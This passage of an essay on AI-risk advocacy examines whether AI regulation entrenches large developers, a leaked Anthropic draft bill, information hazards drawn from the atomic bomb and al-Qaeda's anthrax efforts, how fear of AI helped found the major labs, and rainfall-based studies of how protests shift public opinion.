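A company's support for a rule is a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Makers of safer products often want safety standards, and they may be right.

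### Do AI rules entrench the largest developers?

Critics of AI regulation often cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the biggest AI companies as the bootleggers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for rules often help write them, and so "convert public fears into private moats". It says AI is especially vulnerable to this because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources.

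The simplest argument is that, as with GM seeds, fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose that safety tests, audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Europe's privacy law had a similar effect when it came into force in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites quickly cut back on outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook, although much of the change had faded by the end of the year.

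The weakness in this argument is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, and often do. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's later law, SB 53, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that can spend $100 million on training a model can also afford an auditor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise questions the belief that safety oversight would be fatal to start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them from competition.

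*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes almost the opposite charge, that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and so escape regulation. It notes that some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then didn't observe it. That is fair evidence of hypocrisy but weak evidence of a plan, since each of them could have wanted to stop only if everyone else did too. In 2024 the European Union also passed its AI Act, which places duties on the makers of the most powerful models.

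Companies may well want rules that are too weak to cost them much but strong enough to prevent stricter ones. That would be consistent with both charges and with the companies' opposition to SB 1047.

Rules that exempt small developers could still entrench large ones later. Thresholds based on training cost work as long as the most capable systems are also the most expensive to train. If developers find cheaper ways to build equally capable systems, regulators will either miss dangerous ones or have to extend the rules to many more companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that trying to preserve the old bottlenecks artificially could concentrate the industry and encourage companies to capture their regulators. People who fear a catastrophe might accept that risk, because a few large developers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones.

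### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

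Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by AI developers, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Nathan Calvin of the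 advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

Both bills would override state laws on the most advanced AI, such as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act's override was already contentious. A June draft limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) still judged that the override would do more harm than good as written, but called the rest the best federal proposal so far. Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

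In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it is asking for.

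The draft had some advantages over having no federal law. It would have required outside evaluation, and Hashim thought its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research were better than FRONTIER's. The objection is that Congress would have given up the chance of stronger state laws in exchange. Hashim expected such laws soon, and under the draft only Congress could have tightened the rules.

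The 1965 US law that required health warnings on cigarette packets also protected cigarette companies. Congress passed it a year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The required warning was mild, and the law prevented states from demanding a stronger one on the packet. It also barred federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. Cigarette companies later used the warning as a defence when smokers sued them.

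### Partial rules and early warnings

A weak AI law could also do to campaigners what the test ban did to SANE. Suppose Congress regulated only the models that companies release to the public. Incidents involving ordinary users might become rarer and public worry might fade, while companies kept training and using more powerful systems internally, as the superpowers kept testing underground.

So far, partial concessions haven't had that effect. California's governor recently signed two more AI bills, one of which sets up a registry of AI auditors. Neither requires the "kill switch" in SB 1047, but Representative Ted Lieu renewed the call for one in federal law after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It may be too early to tell. The anti-nuclear movement shrank after a treaty that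 people welcomed with near euphoria, and no AI law has had that reception.

Partial rules can also change what developers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak safety standard applies only to the second company, the final product can be less safe than with no rule, probably because the first company can leave more of the safety work to the second. Appropriate standards for both companies improve safety and performance. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect is in practice.

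A pause announced in advance would tempt AI developers in the same way that the forest owners were tempted. If Congress debated for a year whether to halt training runs above a certain size, companies would have reason to start their largest runs before the vote and to buy chips while they could. They are already racing one another, so the prospect of a pause might not speed them up much. But there are so few leading developers that even one that rushed could do much of the harm the pause was supposed to prevent. North Carolina, by contrast, had thousands of forest owners, and most seem to have left their trees alone.

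## Can warning about a danger speed it up?

Developers who expect a pause have a reason to hurry before it starts. A warning can speed up development even if no law follows, because anything that could kill millions of people must be very powerful, and some listeners will want that power more than they fear the danger.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. In an attention hazard, the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing it out. Someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from. Experts who publicly worry about one method make that choice easier, and the better they identify their own side's weak points, the more they help an enemy.

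Silence can backfire too, because people assume that a secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom also acknowledged that studying threats to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, though he hoped that on balance it reduces those threats. His paper lists ways information can cause harm but doesn't estimate how often it does.

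A warning speeds up a danger only if it reaches someone who can act on it and who wasn't already paying attention. That person must also expect to control the danger, or fear that a rival will act first. Such people may be rare, but a warning that makes 99 listeners cautious and one ambitious can still do harm if the ambitious one has money. But if somebody else would have built the same thing two years later, the warning is responsible only for bringing the danger forward by two years.

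### The letter to Roosevelt

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. In 1939, after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms could split, he urged other physicists not to publish related results. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published anyway. Katja Grace wrote a case study of this episode for MIRI, an AI risk institute. MIRI's summary of it, *New report* (2015), says that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

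That summer Szilard began to fear that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he first wanted Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. Alexander Sachs, an economist with political connections, persuaded him to approach President Roosevelt instead.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a new type of bomb was conceivable and that a single one, exploded in a port, might destroy the port. He asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and speed up their research. He ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He didn't explicitly ask for an American bomb, but the letter clearly suggested one.

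Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met in October. The army's representative told the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars, then agreed to give them $2,000. The committee eventually promised $6,000, which became available only in the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States had run any experiments towards a chain reaction in natural uranium since the previous June.

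The decisive push came from Britain. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014), a historian of nuclear weapons, explains that by early 1941 the American committee thought a bomb was possible but would not come soon. A British committee concluded that it would be much easier than the Americans believed, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them so. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took the work away from the American committee, and by late 1942 it was becoming a full bomb programme. Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been much different without Einstein's letter. Grace also found no sign that the American committee caused the later acceleration, and Szilard remembered the project as a low priority until the British intervened.

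This suggests that the letter did little to speed up the bomb, but the fear behind it may still have done so. The British committee also grew out of a warning. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the government that a bomb was feasible and that Germany might be working on one. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it. Without any such warnings, an American bomb by August 1945 looks unlikely. Some government would probably have built one eventually, because the basic physics was public.

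### What Germany was doing

Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German project was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. According to the Deutsches Museum, Germany and the United States had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. That June Werner Heisenberg, who led the German work, told a military delegation that he was sceptical about building a bomb, and Germany gave up the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The research continued, partly because the physicists could argue that the Americans were probably doing the same.

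The Americans didn't know that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* records that the Manhattan Project's leaders were convinced for most of the war that they were in a race. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's head, sent an intelligence mission to find out how far the Germans had got. According to Time, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later told the Senate that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away". In *Thinking Ahead with . . . Leo Szilard*, a 1962 interview, Szilard guessed that the Germans unconsciously held back because they had so little enthusiasm for giving Hitler a bomb. Heavier bombing and a lack of money are simpler explanations.

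The American programme outlasted its original purpose. In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard began to ask what the project was now for. He wrote a memorandum to warn Roosevelt of an arms race with Russia, but the president died before Szilard could deliver it. Szilard took it instead to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that a show of American power might make Russia easier to manage. On the way back to the station, Szilard reflected that the world might be better off if he had gone into American politics and Byrnes had studied physics in Hungary, because then there would probably have been no atomic bomb.

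Einstein came to regret the letter. Time quotes him telling Newsweek in 1947 that he would have acted differently if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. But the warning was reasonable, because he couldn't have known that in 1939 and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. The physicists had no means of stopping the programme once the reason for it had gone.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

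In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul, reportedly from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri had sent to Atef on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by voicing its worries so often. The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of no more than $4,000.

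The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests that the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need. A photograph of the moment allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

This is unusually clear evidence of an attention hazard, because the person who responded to the warning wrote down that he had. But it doesn't show that al-Qaeda would not have pursued such weapons without the warning. The group had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction by the early 1990s, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026)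 likewise traces the work to a longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that a stalled nuclear effort led the group to try something else.

The most likely interpretation is that al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction and American warnings helped it choose which one. Al-Zawahiri may also have exaggerated. He was trying to interest a colleague in a new project, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it.

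The programme failed. Al-Zawahiri dismissed the first scientist in 2000 for poor results, and the invasion of Afghanistan forced the group to abandon its laboratory the following year. The public warnings therefore led to no known attack, and they helped win support for American defences against one. But Cohen could have made the same case to Congress in private and still won much of the money, without al-Qaeda hearing it.

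### How fear of AI helped to found AI companies

Ord (2022) recommends reading the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map. AI differs importantly from the earlier cases because several of the people who warned about it went on to build it.

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by discussing the dangers of superintelligence. He wrote that if there was ever to be "something approaching absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close", which can be read as a warning or as a reason to build one. Two years later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

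DeepMind also raised money through people who shared this worry. Legg and Hassabis approached Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the 2010 Singularity Summit. The institute now called MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded, organised the summit and had come to focus on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had become alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, also invested. So did Elon Musk, who told CNBC in 2014, after Google had bought the company, that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and wasn't looking for a return.

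OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The two men and several others launched OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

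In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI as a possible catastrophic risk, gave OpenAI $30 million. That was more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million in donations OpenAI has reported receiving as a non-profit. The foundation said publicly that it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, and its head joined OpenAI's board.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, saying they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part. In March 2023, Anthropic argued that research on making powerful AI safe requires access to powerful AI. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but held it back until it was less far ahead of publicly available AI.

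Worry about AI clearly mattered to all three companies. Altman went further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else" and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some motive for saying so, since Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics. But Altman's blog post and email from 2015 support at least his claim about OpenAI.

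### Would others have built them anyway?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the early advocates' mistake was to raise awareness without offering people much to do about it. Someone who became convinced in 2010 that AI would transform the world could donate to a tiny institute or start a company, and ambitious people started companies. Ngo treats this as one case of a wider tendency for movements to bring about what they oppose.

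*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, takes its title from his word for that tendency and offers several more ordinary explanations. Some people ignored advocates' warnings about the danger and built the companies anyway. Others heard that AI was huge but missed that it was a huge threat. Opportunists used the language of safety to raise money. The essay also says Ngo compares the movement with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. Without AI safety advocates, it says, people interested in advanced AI would mostly have been enthusiasts who hardly noticed the risks.

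Legg and Altman had listened to the warning and repeated it in their own words, so the first of these explanations doesn't fit the record well. They concluded that AI was coming regardless and that they would handle it better than others, which is close to how Szilard reasoned about Germany.

A stronger argument is that somebody would have built powerful AI systems without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because so much money and talent was already involved. Google set up a deep learning team in 2011. In 2012 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for a three-person company run by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Google paid $44 million for it. Fear of extinction had little to do with that auction. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

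They might have done it more slowly, though. OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on larger language models. Google already had a capable chatbot when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but had kept it from the public. It released one within four months. The worried founders therefore seem to have sped up AI development, perhaps by a year or two. They also hired many of the researchers who now work on AI safety and might otherwise have had no advanced models to study. Whether that outweighs the lost time depends on how useful their research turns out to be.

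Anthropic's effect is harder to judge. It began after OpenAI had shown that larger models worked, so it can't have started the race, and holding back Claude's release probably slowed the race slightly. But a third strong competitor gives the other two another reason to hurry.

Ngo's explanation implies that a warning should be less dangerous if it comes with a practical demand. That is plausible, but at least one case doesn't fit it well. In March 2023, some executives called in a letter for something very specific, a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed the letter after registering a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

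### Is talk of extinction marketing?

Companies could also benefit from issuing warnings they don't believe. In an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril accused AI executives of doing this. Kayser-Bril writes that tobacco executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and that the nuclear industry always played down the dangers of its reactors. Talking up a future catastrophe, by contrast, lets AI companies suggest that only the makers of such powerful machines can control them.

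Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril adds that earlier government documents, such as a 2016 document from the United States, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI.

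That last point is at best incomplete. A White House report of October 2016 described the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control and cause human extinction, although it concluded that the fear should have little influence on current policy. The larger problem for the marketing theory is that Legg and Altman gave their warnings before they had anything to sell. AI developers also said similar things in private. In a 2017 email that later came out in court, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship based on AI.

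Sincere beliefs can still be good for business. A company that says it may build the most powerful technology in history will interest investors, whatever it says about the risks. Executives also change their emphasis to suit the audience. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have been insincere in 2023, or competition and a new administration may have changed his mind.

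The charge that warnings about AI are marketing matters to campaigners even if it is false, because companies can repeat a warning and drop the demand that came with it. For example, a company can turn "This could kill everyone, so stop" into "This could kill everyone, so trust us to build it".

### Persuading governments

A government that takes "AI is dangerous" to mean "AI is powerful" can spend far more on it than the few hundred million dollars a start-up with the same idea can raise. It can also keep the work secret and treat rivals' progress as a military threat. Some people who support a pause therefore worry that lobbying for one could leave the world worse off, if a few governments decide not to build advanced AI and a few others decide to build it first.

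There are signs that warning about AI has helped to speed it up. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in a long essay that superintelligence was near, that it would be very hard to control and that the United States had to build it before China did. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance accepted the claim that AI would be powerful but rejected the claim that it was dangerous, telling a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI.

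But governments had learned from other sources that AI was powerful. China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, two months after a DeepMind program beat the world's best player at Go, and many analysts think such matches impressed officials in Beijing more than any essay about extinction did. Bostrom had pointed out that showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, when AI safety campaigners had hardly begun to lobby governments.

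Warnings have also produced some cooperation. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration wasn't binding, but governments would probably struggle to negotiate limits on a danger that none of them had discussed. Szilard came to a similar view about the atomic bomb. In 1945 he wanted to keep it secret until the government had decided how to handle it, but he later thought secrecy would have achieved nothing, because a government won't form a policy unless it is under pressure.

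Now that anyone can try a chatbot, telling a government that AI is powerful adds little to what it already knows. But campaigners can still give ministers a reason to race by telling them that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. Ministers have much less reason to race if they are told that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, including the country that builds it first.

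### Evidence that would separate these accounts

The best test of whether worried founders sped up AI would be to measure how far behind them everyone else was. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and within about a year companies in China and South Korea had announced models of comparable size. That suggests a lead of roughly a year, though those companies might have waited much longer to risk the money if they hadn't seen GPT-3 work. Budget requests and internal plans from before May 2020, especially Google's, would show whether anyone else was about to build a model that large.

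Early investors and employees could say what they would have done without the AI safety movement. If Thiel would have backed DeepMind after meeting its founders at an ordinary technology conference, the movement did little more than give them a place to meet. Its warnings may have changed who employed OpenAI's first researchers more than how fast they worked, if they would otherwise have stayed at Google.

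To support the charge that these warnings are marketing, critics would need the kind of evidence that eventually exposed the tobacco companies, whose own files showed that they had privately accepted what they publicly disputed. For AI, that would be evidence that executives privately dismissed the risk of extinction while warning politicians about it. The emails released so far show that OpenAI's founders took the risk seriously in private, but those emails come from the company's first few years, before it had much revenue to protect.

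Campaigners made the arms race worse if officials funded AI programmes because warnings about superintelligence made them want to build it first, but had little effect if officials were mostly reacting to rivals' products and military uses. Cabinet papers and budget documents might show which it was, but most of them will stay secret for decades.

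## When does protest turn the public against a cause?

Records showing why officials funded AI may stay secret for decades, but researchers can already use surveys and election results to study how protest affects the public. The main difficulty is that people tend to march for causes that are gaining support anyway. If a county has a large march and later votes as the marchers wanted, it might have voted that way without the march.

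### Using rain as an experiment

Rain can serve as a natural experiment because it makes some protests smaller more or less at random. Researchers use it in five steps:

1. Choose a protest that took place in hundreds of towns on the same day.
2. For each county, compare that day's rain with the normal amount for the place and time of year. Seattle is wetter than Phoenix and also votes differently, so raw rainfall would mix up weather with politics.
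3. Check that unexpected rain made the protests smaller.
4. Compare later votes or opinions in counties that had unexpected rain with those in counties that didn't.
5. Divide the difference in votes by the difference in attendance. If rain kept 100 people away from a protest and their side later got 1,000 fewer votes in that county, each protester was worth ten votes.

This method only works if rain affected votes solely through the protest. Placebo tests check for this by repeating the analysis where the protest can't have had any effect. For instance, rain in 2009 can't have changed how people voted in 2008, so if it predicts those votes, the rainy counties must have differed from the others in some other way. Researchers also repeat the analysis using rain on days without a protest. If that rain predicts the election equally well, something other than the protest explains the result.

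Testing hundreds of other dates also shows how often luck alone produces an effect as large as the one researchers found. They need this check because rain falls on neighbouring counties at the same time, so data from 2,700 counties contain far fewer than 2,700 independent tests, and researchers who treat the counties as independent can mistake luck for evidence.

### Four American protests

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due, conservatives held "Tea Party" rallies across the country against taxes and government spending. Andreas Madestam and colleagues found that where it rained, the Republicans' share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections was about 1.6 percentage points lower. They estimated that each additional protester brought in about 13 Republican votes. The Democrats did no better in the rainy counties, so the rallies probably worked mainly by getting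 more conservatives to vote. Placebo tests supported the finding, as rain on the day of the rallies didn't predict the 2008 result, and it had a larger effect on the 2010 vote than rain on almost any of 627 other dates.

The Women's March took place the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017. Larreboure and González estimated that it raised turnout in the 2018 elections and helped female candidates of both parties. But rain didn't predict how many people marched, so they used a statistical procedure to pick a combination of weather measures that did. That gives researchers more ways to arrive at a positive result, so this study is somewhat weaker than the one on the Tea Party.

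Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places where it had rained that day were less supportive of spending on the environment. The effect was clearest among those who had been of school age in 1970. Birth defects were also more common in those places about ten years later. They suggest that rain made the events smaller, which weakened support for environmental protection, and that the resulting increase in pollution harmed babies in the womb.

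Few studies measure activism's effects on people's health, and this one passed unusually careful placebo tests. Rain on other days around that date didn't predict birth defects. The evidence on pollution is weaker, because only carbon monoxide, of five pollutants, was clearly higher where it had rained, and two were slightly lower. Either Earth Day reduced some pollutant that nobody measured well, or the result is due to chance.

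Evidence that protest can backfire comes from April 1968, when riots broke out in more than 100 American cities after the murder of Martin Luther King. Omar Wasow used rainfall to estimate the riots' effect on that November's presidential election, and found that violent protest cost the Democrats about 5.6 points among white voters. Richard Nixon, the Republican, won the popular vote by less than one point, so Wasow concluded that the violence probably decided the election. The Democrats had passed the decade's main civil rights laws, so their defeat was also a serious loss for the rioters' cause.

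Wasow also found that counties near non-violent civil rights protests moved towards the Democrats. He compared similar counties rather than using a chance event that affected where protests happened, so the result may reflect activists choosing places that were already changing.

Riots don't always turn the public against a cause. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, probably because more residents, both black and white, turned out to vote. A local vote on schools gave people a way to respond to the riot's causes, whereas in 1968 voters frightened by riots could support Nixon, who campaigned on law and order.

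### Dickens's pooled estimates

In 2025 Michael Dickens combined these studies and put their results on a roughly common scale. He had given money to PauseAI US in 2024 and disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work. For the three peaceful protests, the table compares places that had good weather on the day with places that had bad weather.

| Protest | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error |
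|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the vote | +1.55 | 0.69 |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women's share of the vote | +2.48 | 0.64 |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental protection | +0.90 | 0.53 |
| Violent protest, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.56 | 2.48 |

An estimate at least twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The Earth Day estimate is below that threshold, but the estimate for people who were young at the time meets it.

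Dickens left out a study of the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Klein Teeselink and Melios had estimated that the protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 2.7 points, but their method failed its placebo tests. Rain in the two weeks beginning 29 April, about a month before the protests started, appeared to affect the November election almost as much as rain during the protests. Six of the nine placebo periods gave a statistically significant result, when chance should produce fewer than one on average. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggested that a wet spring often leads into a wet summer, so rain in April partly stands in for rain in June. That may be true, but the method still can't separate the protests' effect from the effect of something else about rainy counties.

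Dickens's main estimate is that if an extra 1% of the population protests, their side's share of the vote rises by about 12 points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 20 points. This is based on only two studies, one of the Tea Party and one of the Women's March. Adding back the Black Lives Matter study lowers the estimate to about 8 points.

Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find an effect. To test how much this could matter, Dickens added an imaginary study for each real one, with the same precision but no effect. Adding these two studies lowered the estimate to about 6 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The test was deliberately harsh, but it shows that the original result is not firm.

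His estimates of the risk of backfire depend even more on which protests he groups together. The chance that a peaceful protest would lose votes was close to zero when he kept peaceful protests separate, but about 20% when he combined them with the violence of 1968. Separating them makes sense because the violent protests clearly had a different effect. But two or three successes can't show how often peaceful protest fails, and Dickens warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

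The peaceful protests studied were also large, nationwide and American, and many people already shared their aims. Dickens gives a 90% chance that protest works in some contexts, but acknowledges that protesters with more radical demands might be more likely to put people off. Social Change Lab, whose earlier review he was checking, had medium confidence that protest can shift votes by 2% to 5% and low confidence that it can influence policy.

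### Blocking roads and breaking windows

Most disruptive protests are neither riots nor peaceful marches, and no natural experiment has measured their effects. Psychologists have studied them by describing protests to people and asking for their opinions. Nima Orazani and colleagues combined 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments, and found that people support a movement more when its protests are non-violent. The effect was almost twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones, so the true effect is probably smaller than published studies suggest.

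In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on extreme protest, which they defined as actions that people see as harmful to others or highly disruptive. Their examples included blocking a motorway and vandalising property. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. Whether they had already agreed with the movement made little difference.

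Feinberg and colleagues traced this to how much participants identified with the movement, meaning how far they saw its members as people like them. Participants judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and so identified with them less. The researchers partly assumed the order of these steps, because they measured them all in the same sitting. But the main result is convincing, because it held for different causes and tactics.

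Actions that turn the public against a cause can also win it attention that a polite march wouldn't get. Feinberg and colleagues call this tradeoff the activist's dilemma. Experiments can't measure the benefit of attention, because every participant has to read about the protest, whereas outside the laboratory people may never hear of an inoffensive group.

### When radicals help moderates

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested its effect in 2022 with 2,772 people, in one experiment on animal rights and another on climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group alongside a description of a second group from the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. By comparison, the moderates seemed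 more reasonable and easier to identify with.

Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect. If this carries over to AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban wouldn't by itself make PauseAI look moderate, but its blockades might.

Some evidence of this effect comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after. They reported in 2024 that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

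That is a small change, and the study had no comparison group. The annual United Nations climate conference opened in the same week, so people following the news heard about climate change for other reasons too. The finding is believable mainly because it matches the experiments.

Extreme tactics can lower support for the people who use them and raise it for others in the same movement. Feinberg and colleagues mostly asked about the group that blocked the road, whereas Ostarek and colleagues asked about a group that had taken no part in the disruption. Whether the movement gains overall depends on which group the government listens to. The movement can withstand having an unpopular radical group if ministers negotiate with the moderates, as Social Change Lab thinks happened with home insulation after Insulate Britain's blockades.

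The results on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. Support fell in most of the experiments on extreme tactics, but the British survey found no comparable fall in support for climate policy. One possible reason is that Britons had been hearing about climate change for decades, so they learned little from one more protest about whether it mattered. People who know less about an issue may judge it more by how its advocates behave.

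Protests for animals have had less favourable results. In April 2023, activists from Animal Rising got onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's best-known horse race, and delayed the start by about 15 minutes. Social Change Lab found that people who had heard more about the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals soon afterwards, but the difference had largely disappeared six months later. In separate experiments, Rachel Menzies and colleagues found that even peaceful vegan protests could worsen attitudes to veganism.

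A likely explanation is that most people eat meat, so protesters against it are accusing them of doing something wrong, whereas climate protesters can blame oil companies. AI campaigners can also choose between criticizing users and criticizing companies. More than a billion people now use AI, and a protest against the companies that build the most powerful systems will probably annoy fewer of them than a protest against using chatbots.

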